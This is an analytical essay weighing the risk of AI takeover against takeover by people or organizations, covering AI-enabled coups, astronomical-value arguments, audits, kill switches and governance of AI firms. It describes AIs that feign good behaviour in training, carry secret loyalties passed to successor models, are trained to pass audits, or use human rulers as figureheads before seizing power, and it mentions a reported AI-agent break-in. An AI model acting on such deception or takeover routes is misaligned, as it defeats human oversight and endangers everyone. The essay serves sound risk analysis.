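Davidson also posted the argument on LessWrong, as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, where readers objected that good behavior during training is weak evidence of an AI's goals. An AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because behaving badly would ruin its chance to take over. Davidson has a related worry that future models will probably spend much more of their training on automated tasks such as writing software, where the reward is for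 getting things done. Events since he wrote, such as the break-in by AI agents at OpenAI in July 2026, fit that worry better than they fit his argument's premise.

A fair comparison is between the people who would take over the world and the AI systems that would, because neither are typical of their kind. Those AI systems could be worse than those people even if AI is better than humans on average, because people know much less about what values AI will have than about human values.

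Even if AI systems have better values than humans on average, the AI systems that would seize power could have worse values than the humans who would. Suppose we score values on an invented scale where higher is better, and human scores are spread evenly from 30 to 70 and AI scores from 0 to 140. The human average is 50 and the AI average is 70. If only those scoring below 40 would seize power, the humans who would do so average 35 and the AI systems average 20.

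Davidson gives this argument some weight but thinks that whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect rules and other people's rights. Someone with excellent goals might still take over to achieve them.

**An AI takeover shows that alignment failed, but perhaps only in part.** Developers try to give an AI good goals and to make it accept correction (corrigibility). If an AI takes over, corrigibility has clearly failed, but Davidson regards the takeover as only moderate evidence that the AI's goals are bad too. The AI might want roughly what people want but refuse to let anyone stop it.

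One commenter thought this was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because the difficulty that lets an AI take over also tends to make its goals worse. Another pointed out that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a world where it barely fails with one where it barely succeeds. An AI whose alignment barely failed would be more likely to have kept some human values, which supports Davidson's side.

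**People who want to rule the world are often cruel.** Davidson expects anyone who seized control of the world to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). People also hurt others out of sadism or revenge, whereas an AI with strange goals would have little reason to cause suffering as an end in itself. But he also suggests that much cruelty is a means to an end, and that a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less use for it. That may be optimistic. Stalin's worst purges came years after he had defeated his main rivals, though he may never have felt secure.

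**People make more mistakes.** A human ruler might bungle a threat or mishandle a dangerous technology, and Davidson thinks this matters a great deal. But he admits that a ruler who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. Anyone who had used AI to conquer the world would have such advice available, so they would make more mistakes than an AI only if they ignored it.

The LessWrong reply most relevant to severity is that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone. Many goals an AI might acquire by accident would lead to human extinction, whether or not the AI cared about people. Hardly anyone wants everyone dead, because most of what people want beyond food and shelter involves others. A ruler who wants to be loved or feared, for example, needs other people to exist.

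A critic answered that every conqueror so far has needed other people. Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed its cooperation. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines he preferred, the critic thought, he might well have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. A dictator whose machines could fight and farm would no longer need to spare soldiers and farmers. The first commenter replied that even then some people would survive, and with them the chance of a better world later. That reply is strong if the dictatorship might end, but a permanent dictatorship would leave no such chance.

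Suppose, again with invented numbers, that extinction is worth 0 and a free and flourishing future is worth 100. An AI takeover has a 70 percent chance of leaving nothing of value and a 30 percent chance of a future worth 40, so its expected value is 12. A human takeover has a 90 percent chance of a drab future worth 30 and a 10 percent chance of a hellish one worth −100, so its expected value is 17. If the chance of the hellish future is 20 percent instead, the expected value of the human takeover falls to 4, making it worse than the AI takeover. Which takeover is worse can therefore depend on how likely the human ruler is to be a sadist, and we have little evidence about that for someone with this much power. Davidson gives good reasons not to assume that a human ruler would be better, but his reasons for thinking a machine would be better depend heavily on how models behave while people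 can still correct them.

### Harm that falls short of catastrophe

Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb, called Maxipok, that people acting for the general good should maximize the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it ignores how much better one OK outcome is than another. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule with an imagined choice about world government.

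In the example, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable. The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

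P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is how good the future would be on average if humanity avoided one. The subscript 0 means doing nothing, and 1 means taking the action. If the future without a world government is worth 100, then:

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Creating the world government adds one point by preventing extinction and subtracts five by making the future worse. Under Maxipok, people should still create it. The figures are invented, and if the risk of extinction from terrorism were above 5 percent, the world government would do more good than harm.

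Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. One reason to think so is that any decent civilization might eventually work out what is good and pursue it, though a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. A second reason is that value may have an upper limit that many good futures would approach. Such a limit is more plausible for good futures than for bad ones, since making a hell ten times larger seems to make it much worse. A third reason is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than all others, so other uses would add almost no value by comparison. The paper leaves that possibility open, but points out that different groups might divide the universe's resources among themselves. If a tenth went to the best uses, the future could have a tenth of its possible value.

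If such middling futures are likely, then organizations matter more than a list of existential catastrophes would suggest. A group of governments that never killed or enslaved everyone could still write unjust rules for settling space, or deny digital minds any rights, and those rules might last. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines "grand challenges" as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The harm has to persist to matter this much, but most laws and institutions in history have disappeared. The argument therefore depends on some kind of lock-in being likely, as does the argument about dictatorship.

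### When danger never ends

Parfit's comparison makes preventing extinction look extremely valuable because humanity's future could be so long. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think the danger is very high can't assume such a long future, because if humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long even if it survives this one.

Suppose each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

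v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20 percent per century and each century humanity survives is worth v, the expected value of the future is 4v, only four times the value of one century. Now suppose that someone removes all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. Humanity is certain to get through this century, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total is 5v, so removing this century's risk adds the value of one century.

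If the risk is 0.1 percent per century, the future is worth 999 centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000, again a gain of one century. A pessimist and an optimist should therefore put the same value on making this century perfectly safe, although the pessimist is removing 200 times as much risk.

The same reasoning applies to removing a single danger. Suppose AI accounts for one percentage point of the risk of extinction this century, and someone eliminates it. The gain is 0.01 × v/r, where r is now the risk in each later century:

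| Risk in each later century | Value of removing one point of risk now |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 centuries |
| 2% | 0.5 centuries |
| 0.1% | 10 centuries |

In the first row, preventing the AI catastrophe has an expected value of about five years of human civilization. If organizations go on threatening humanity with war and engineered disease in every later century, surviving a singularity now is worth less, and so is protecting humanity from organizations for only one century.

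Thorstad's simplest model assumes that every century is equally valuable. If later centuries have more people living better lives, the gains from reducing risk are larger, but high continuing risk reduces them by an even greater factor. The model also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so it can't represent a dictatorship that people survive, or a stable world government that keeps them safe from extinction for a million years while making their lives bad.

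### A time of perils

Many people who think the risk is high reply that it won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations go through a dangerous period between acquiring powerful technology and learning to control it. If humanity is in such a period now and reaches safety soon, surviving this century could be worth a great deal.

*High risk, low reward* tests this reply by supposing that the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and 0.1 percent afterward. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is then worth:

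| Length of the dangerous period | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 16 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

So the reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the world is very safe afterward. If the later risk is 1 percent per century, even a two-century period gives a value of just 1.6 centuries.

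Thorstad doubts that either condition holds. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how greater wisdom would make humanity thousands of times safer. A world government, for example, would be responsible for about 20 times as many people as the government of a country with 5 percent of the world's population, so it would have at most about 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction.

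The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and less need for extra consumption. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption creates the danger, but most people who expect a catastrophe blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one toward it.

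Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This may be the most important case for comparing harmful organizations with a singularity. If a successful singularity made the world permanently safe, getting it right would protect the whole future, while preventing one more war would only keep humanity going until the next danger. But an authority strong enough to prevent every war would also be strong enough to rule forever, so anyone who relies on this possibility has to care a good deal about who controls that authority.

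### Counting only people now alive

All of these arguments give great weight to people who don't exist yet. On the simplest person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who exist now. Extinction would still be a disaster, since it would kill eight billion people, but a war that killed 99 percent of them would be almost as bad. Parfit's second step, from that war to extinction, would therefore be much smaller than the first.

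Counting each death equally can reverse the ranking of the two dangers. In the 2008 Oxford survey, respondents rated AI slightly more likely than war to cause extinction, but far less likely to kill at least a billion people. With about 6.7 billion people alive at the time, their answers imply around 340 million expected deaths from AI and at least 530 million from war. These totals are crude, partly because many of the victims would have been born after 2008.

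A person-affecting view also gives more weight to what living people could gain from a singularity. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more if it goes well. The second figure is roughly how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people more years on average than never launching it when:

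(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent, so the result comes mostly from the assumption about aging.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also models a case in which safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year. The best delay is then about eight months if the initial risk is 20 percent, and a little over nine years if it is 50 percent. The best delay also depends on how much people value the distant years of their own lives. If the risk is 50 percent and safety work achieves nothing, someone who values all years equally should launch at once, but someone who discounts future years by 3 percent annually should never launch. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says his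 analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that most people would never accept such odds. He expects them to reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life. Many also care about people who haven't been born. A developer who launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses surgery for themselves. Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first.

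Another critic noticed that, under the simple model, killing 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would also count as an improvement, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept that trade, which suggests that people care about more than the average number of years lived.

Permanent dictatorship could matter a lot even on a person-affecting view, although most of its victims would live in the future. If the dictator's machines cured aging, people alive today might spend 1,400 years under the regime. A ruler who seized power before such treatments existed could also deny them to everyone outside a favored group.

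For later victims, the view faces the non-identity problem. A dictatorship would change who met and had children, so after a few generations it would rule over people who would never have existed without it. If their lives were bleak but still worth living, then on a narrow person-affecting view the regime would not have made them worse off. Many philosophers have seen results like this as the most serious objection to such views. Elliott writes in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that a growing number now accept this conclusion, while others have developed wider versions that avoid it. On a wider version, the better lives that people would have led in a free world could count against the dictatorship, even though they would have been different people.

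## How organizations and advanced AI make each other more dangerous

Harmful organizations and advanced AI have causes in common, but surveys usually give each a separate figure, as though one danger could be removed without changing the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance of an AI arms race, and that each danger has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if the race happens and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. A survey would put each danger at 6 percent, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 11.5 percent. Eliminating one of the dangers would reduce that to 6 percent. Preventing the race, which isn't itself one of the two dangers, would reduce it to about 4 percent.

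### Organizations build the AI

An AI system gets its aims from training, and organizations do nearly all the training. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, point out that technology companies want profit, which often puts them at odds with the rest of society. An AI that obeys such a company could therefore be dangerous. They also expect an arms race between states or companies to reward cutting corners on safety. If developers were still doing so when someone built AI with human-level general intelligence, the AI might not obey them, and the result could be catastrophic.

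*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead in AI could become lasting dominance. Suppose two countries follow the same path of development, with one six months ahead. If abilities double every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If the doubling time shrinks to three months, the same six-month lead makes it 4 times as capable, and if it shrinks to one month, 64 times. The leader could then seize sources of power that nobody has exploited yet. The gap widens like this only if growth is faster than exponential. METR's findings at Anthropic make such growth more plausible but don't establish it.

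A rogue AI could take over the world more easily if one organization already dominated it. In a world of many independent armies, ministries and companies, a misaligned AI would have to get past all of them. If one organization had already put them under a single command and staffed them with machines, the AI would need to control only that organization. In 2012, one of sbenthall's commenters couldn't imagine a superintelligence remaining under the control of any organization that existed before it. If that's right, someone who used a superintelligence to conquer the world might not rule for long.

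### What AI offers someone who wants to rule

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall or leak, and workers can strike. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where those who took power in a military coup became so unpopular that they handed it back to a more democratic government. The officers might have stayed in power if machines could have done the work of everyone who was refusing to cooperate.

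Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development, and identify three factors that would make a coup more likely.

Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A head of state already has legitimate authority over the army, so asking for military AI that follows their orders might seem reasonable, especially during a war. It's also hard to specify what such a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what the law requires.

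AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this, particularly if AI had replaced the employees who might have noticed. Each generation of systems could then pass the loyalty on to the next.

Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves, which would give them better advice and tools than the courts, legislators and rivals trying to stop them. This could happen even if no army or ministry ever used advanced AI, and it would make both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange.

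Forethought says the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Established democracies would also be vulnerable. Davidson told AXRP that they have been fairly resistant to military coups, but less resistant to elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela and Hungary.

Some parts of the argument have stronger evidence than others. History clearly shows that rulers depend on cooperation. Researchers have also trained models to hide their aims, though Forethought described such deception in 2025 as basic, easy to discover and laborious to produce. For the rest of the argument, the report relies on invented scenarios and assumes AI "much more advanced" than any that existed when it was published. AI has since taken over a good deal of research work at OpenAI, which makes it easier to imagine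 a laboratory with very few human witnesses, though replacing an army would take much longer.

The threat of an AI-enabled coup closely resembles that of an AI takeover. In both cases, capable AI systems reach positions of power with aims their overseers don't know about, and then act on those aims. The difference is whether the aims arose by accident in training or somebody put them there. Outsiders might not be able to tell which they were facing until very late. Davidson thinks a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, and judges AI-enabled coups to be comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected.

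### Whether a coup would prevent an AI takeover

One reader objected that preventing a human takeover could do harm if an AI takeover would be worse. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10 percent of the value of humanity's future and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A successful coup might end the competition that makes AI takeover likely. If so, anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10 percent should prefer the coup.

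Davidson argues that a group relying on AI to seize power would make an AI takeover easier. Most people would oppose the group, so it could hardly rely on them to monitor its AI. Davidson also expects the group to do things that safety researchers warn against, such as training AI to conceal its loyalties and pass audits, deploying it without proper safeguards, and following its plans without fully understanding them. The prospect of ruling the world would also intensify the AI race, because the winner would gain more and the losers could lose everything. A misaligned AI could also offer ambitious people power in return for influence of its own, a strategy Davidson compares to the conquistadors' use of local rivalries.

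The objector's arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover without a coup is 20 percent, for an expected loss of 20 percent of the future's value. If q is the chance that AI takes over after a coup, the expected loss with a coup, in percentage points, is:

100q + 10(1 − q)

This reaches 20 when q is about 11 percent. On these figures, a coup does more harm than good if the plotters have more than about a one in nine chance of losing control of their AI.

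Another commenter thought that if AI helped someone take over a country and then handed over the power, alignment had probably gone quite well. But in that case an AI takeover was already unlikely, so the coup did little to prevent one. The AI might also keep the new ruler as a figurehead for as long as that was useful, for instance while other countries still had rival systems. Forethought similarly argues that a coup might succeed only until the misaligned systems behind it seized power themselves.

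This weakens the objection considerably, but it doesn't show that every measure against coups also reduces the risk of AI takeover. Davidson agrees that people should be very cautious about measures that reduce one risk but increase the other.

### AI that already exists

The two dangers can interact without advanced AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or makes humanity worse at responding to one, even though it may not cause one by itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

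They argue that AI was already such a factor in 2022. Rivalry over AI between nuclear-armed states could make a first strike more likely, as could cyberattacks that changed how much each side knew about the other. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, often ones that anger or misinform them. A misinformed and divided public is less likely to follow health advice in a pandemic or to agree on what to do about climate change. Governments of every kind had also bought AI surveillance systems, which make a stable repressive regime easier to maintain.

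Companies gain power over states too. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The companies showed their power, but they didn't clearly defeat the government, since the two sides eventually reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also note that Alphabet's yearly revenue of $183 billion would have made it the 54th richest country by GDP. This comparison overstates the company's size, because GDP counts only the value an economy adds, while revenue also includes what a company pays its suppliers.

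Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these connections as a diagram, with arrows leading from present AI to each kind of existential risk. But the arrows don't show how likely each link is. If a path has four links and each has a one in five chance of holding, the whole path has a 0.16 percent chance. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, such as faster vaccine research, so we can't use the diagram to judge whether AI increases existential risk on balance.

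### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without anyone seizing it. Citizens influence states and markets openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't run without them. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content, even if it doesn't care about them.

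AI could remove that reason one job at a time. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself, as the governments of some oil-rich countries do. Companies would replace workers because their competitors had, and AI would produce more of the culture that shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce one another. People who lost their bargaining power at work might turn to the state for protection, but the state would also need them less.

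This scenario falls between the two dangers that sbenthall compared. Companies and governments would hurt people because their incentives led them to, and AI would free them to follow those incentives. This could happen without a malicious organization or a rebellious AI, so someone who considered only dictators and rogue machines would miss it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful test for such arguments. Concentrated power isn't in itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why people can't correct it. Kulveit and colleagues address the second part by arguing that people's means of correction depend on people being needed. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A slow process, however, gives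 people time to notice and object.

Recent American politics offers some evidence for both sides. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash that gave Democrats large majorities in November 2026, so voters could evidently still punish a government over AI. But four in five Americans wanted safety rules even if the rules slowed development, and federal policy had moved the other way. That gap may be due more to one president than to citizens becoming unnecessary, since most still have jobs and pay taxes.

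### Measures that affect both dangers

The table shows roughly whether each measure seems likely to raise or lower the risks. It distinguishes insiders who would seize power, such as a head of state or a company executive, from outside attackers such as terrorists.

| Measure | Takeover by insiders | Takeover by AI | Attacks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging AI projects into one | Raises | Probably lowers | Lowers |
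| Sharing the best AI with several trusted bodies | Lowers | Unclear | Raises slightly |
| Outside audits | Lowers | Lowers | Little effect |
| Slowing development everywhere | Probably lowers | Lowers | Delays |
| Using AI for defense | Depends who controls it | Depends on its alignment | Lowers |

**Centralization.** A single national project would have no equal capable of checking its systems for secret loyalties. With no competitors, it would have less reason to share its best AI, and the government would depend on it for everything. Forethought acknowledges that one project wouldn't have to race against domestic rivals, could spend more on safety, and could better protect its models from theft. Davidson guesses that merging projects would increase the risk of a human takeover and reduce the risk from misaligned AI. He advises people who fear a human takeover to be wary of opposing a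 merger, and people who fear misaligned AI to be wary of demanding one. Forethought recommends avoiding centralization unless other risks make it necessary, but people who fear misaligned AI think those risks do, so most of the disagreement remains.

Letting everyone use the most capable AI would prevent a small group from monopolizing it, but would also give it to groups like Aum Shinrikyo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. Forethought proposes basing access on what the AI can do. Most people could have AI that is good at strategy, while several government bodies would jointly oversee AI that can develop weapons. AI that finds security flaws would go first to the people who protect critical systems. This is sensible if the abilities can be separated, but a general-purpose model may have all of them.

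Theft could undo any such plan. 80,000 Hours thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American companies' models, which would give it more extensive access than the US government has. Better security against outsiders would prevent this theft, but the companies' own executives would then have exclusive access unless the security measures restricted them too.

Audits help with both dangers more clearly than the other measures do, because an auditor can look for a hidden aim without knowing whether a person put it there. A proper audit requires access to the model's internal workings and training data, and preferably its training code. Controls that stop executives from tampering with models can also stop a misaligned AI from passing its aims on to its successors. But auditors may miss things if their AI is weaker than the company's, and if they borrow the company's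 AI, they have to trust the system they are examining.

Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like an employee's. A White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Much depends on who chooses the evaluators. One reader of the coup report worried that leaders who feared a coup would install their own allies to supervise the laboratories.

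Forethought also wants developers to train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. This makes a human takeover harder, but it requires AI that will sometimes disobey its commander, and a misaligned system that did so could be very dangerous. A commenter preferred AI that people can always readjust, because a mistake in its values would otherwise be permanent. But a usurper would also want AI that whoever is in charge can readjust. Requiring several people to approve important military orders, as Forethought suggests, avoids some of this difficulty because the AI then has less to judge for itself.

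### Slowing down, and who holds the brakes

Slowing AI development would give safety researchers more time to work, and courts and legislatures more time to write rules against misuse. It would also make a six-month lead less decisive than it would be during very fast growth. These benefits depend on rivals slowing down too, because if only the careful developers do, a less careful company or a repressive government may take the lead. In an essay that Semafor summarized in January 2026, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

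Amodei's November proposal is meant to manage this conflict. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or deploying them internally, and the government could block models that failed independent safety tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down isn't enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

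A government that can block a model can restrain a reckless company, but it can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or to demand private access to the model in return for approval. The same law could reduce the risk of AI takeover and increase the risk of human takeover. Its effect would depend on who made the decision and whether a court could overturn it. Amodei's requirement for independent testing helps, because officials would have to cite evidence beyond their own judgment.

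Congress was already considering similar powers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, introduced in July, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The act would also provide for independent organizations to assess companies' practices. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. An off switch helps against a rogue AI no matter who controls it, but if one official could use it on every company's AI, it would also help someone planning a coup.

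The government has already improvised a power of this kind. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian report, quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the kill switch bill, as saying that the Commerce Department, worried about hacking, had awkwardly relied on an export law to delay the public release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A law written for the purpose could specify when officials may intervene and how a company can appeal, which would probably be safer on both counts than stretching an export law.

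In September, President Trump dismissed calls for an AI slowdown and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. 80,000 Hours sees signs that whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting and kill switches might get that much support. Whistleblowers could expose a misaligned model or one with a secret loyalty, but only while AI companies still employ people who would notice.

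### Using AI against harmful organizations

Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or used maliciously. The clearest case is computer security, where AI can find software flaws for people to fix before attackers use them. Fixing these flaws protects hospitals from criminals and armies from usurpers, and makes it harder for a rogue AI to spread. But finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it, so Forethought wants several parties to monitor the work.

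Surveillance is a harder case. An AI system that searched purchases and messages might have led the Japanese police to Aum much sooner, but it could also find a government's peaceful opponents. A state that used it to stop groups as weak as Aum might be accepting a larger risk of permanent dictatorship in return for a small gain in safety.

Defensive AI can also create the conditions for an AI takeover. A country that relied on AI to guard its networks and weapons against a hostile neighbor would be giving AI the access it would need to take control. Having systems from several developers check one another reduces this risk, unless they share a flaw.

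### Control of an AI company

Anthropic's October 2026 share filing shows how a company can protect itself from one harmful influence while becoming more dependent on a few people. Its seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, any four of them can decide how to cast that vote. A separate trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board.

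Investors who wanted faster growth couldn't force Anthropic to hurry, which should reduce the risk of a careless AI catastrophe, but they also couldn't stop the founders from doing something dangerous. The seven founders share their vote, whereas The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that SpaceX, which also went public recently, concentrated power in Elon Musk alone. Seven people are harder to corrupt than one, though these seven have worked together for years and two are siblings.

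The founders' control doesn't last forever. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three remain in the group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears. This schedule is reasonable for an ordinary company, but many forecasts now place AI better than the best human researchers within the founders' likely tenure.

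The trust is the more important check on the founders, because its directors can outvote them on the board. But neither the trustees nor the shareholders manage the company from day to day. An executive who used an unreleased model for private ends wouldn't need a vote, and the directors might not find out unless employees, auditors or the model's own safeguards alerted them. Anthropic warns investors in the filing that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", which would be just as hard for a board to discover.

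## Where extra effort does the most good

Most people deciding which of these two dangers to address control only a small part of the world's effort, such as one donation, one career or one agency's budget. They need to know how much an extra unit of work would achieve, which is the size of the danger multiplied by the share that unit would remove. That share depends heavily on what other people are already doing and on when the work happens, so an extra dollar can do more good when spent on the smaller danger.

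### Working now or later

In 2014 Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, about how the value of work against existential risk depends on when it is done. One effect favors waiting. The further away a danger is, the less people can tell about what form it will take and what would prevent it. Someone who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might learn that another part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. His worry was reasonable, because nobody in 2014 could have studied the kind of AI we have now. Ord pointed out in 2026 that nine years earlier there were no large language models and no transformers, the design that underlies them.

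Ord also gave four reasons to start early. Correcting a wrong course does more good the sooner it happens. Lasting self-improvement, such as a university degree or better management, pays off over more years if it comes first. Early effort can also grow. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labor after two or three decades, and an hour spent recruiting people to the cause might produce a hundred hours of later work, at least until the people who are easiest to persuade have joined. The last reason, which Ord called serial depth, is that some research has to go through stages that extra staff can't shorten, just as builders can't start a skyscraper's second floor until they finish the first. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

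He concluded that people should spend the following decade mainly on choosing a direction, improving their abilities and recruiting, and do more of the research on specific risks afterward. He allowed for exceptions, such as early research that shows whether a danger is credible. The advice relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. In 2026 a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum invited readers to look back on the essay. One reader agreed that the movement had been a marked success but thought it had several times drained people and money from projects that were growing well. This is one person's impression and would be hard to test.

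Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to delay work on harmful organizations, because people can study them today. Ord also thought nearsightedness mattered least for general-purpose resources such as money and political influence, whose owners can decide later how to use them. These resources should be useful to anyone who can't tell which of the two dangers is worse, since an experienced civil servant or a rich foundation can switch from one to the other. But they take years to build up, which is too long if the shortest AI forecasts are right.

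### Early AI and late AI

EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives two reasons to favor near-term risks. People see them more clearly, and only people working now can address them, whereas others can deal with distant risks later. Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned these reasons into a formula in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He asked whether AI safety researchers should prepare for human-level AI arriving within 20 years or in 20 to 70 years.

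He began with the expected value v of a little extra work on a problem. It equals the probability p that people will have to face the problem, multiplied by the probability m that the extra work solves it:

v = p × m

Estimating m is hard when nobody knows how difficult the problem is. Suppose that making AI safe could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, and that success is equally likely to come in each tenfold step of that range. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes a hundred times as much work. One extra researcher-year adds about 1 point if the total would otherwise be 10, and about 0.01 points if it would be 1,000.

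In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, and the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to that total. Cotton-Barratt therefore wrote:

m = n / r

Here r is all the relevant work that people will have done by the time they need a solution, and n allows for nearsightedness by measuring how useful a unit of work is now compared with one done close to the deadline. Comparing early AI (E) with late AI (L) gives:

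v(E) / v(L) = p(E)/p(L) × n(E)/n(L) × r(L)/r(E)

The last ratio is inverted because an extra unit is worth less when the total is larger. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked. He also asked how much work people had already done on each problem.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
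| Probability, early to late | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Usefulness of work now, early to late | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total resources, late to early | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done, late to early | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

With the medians, the formula gives:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but that an extra unit of work on early AI would do about three times as much good, mainly because people would have much longer to work on the late problem.

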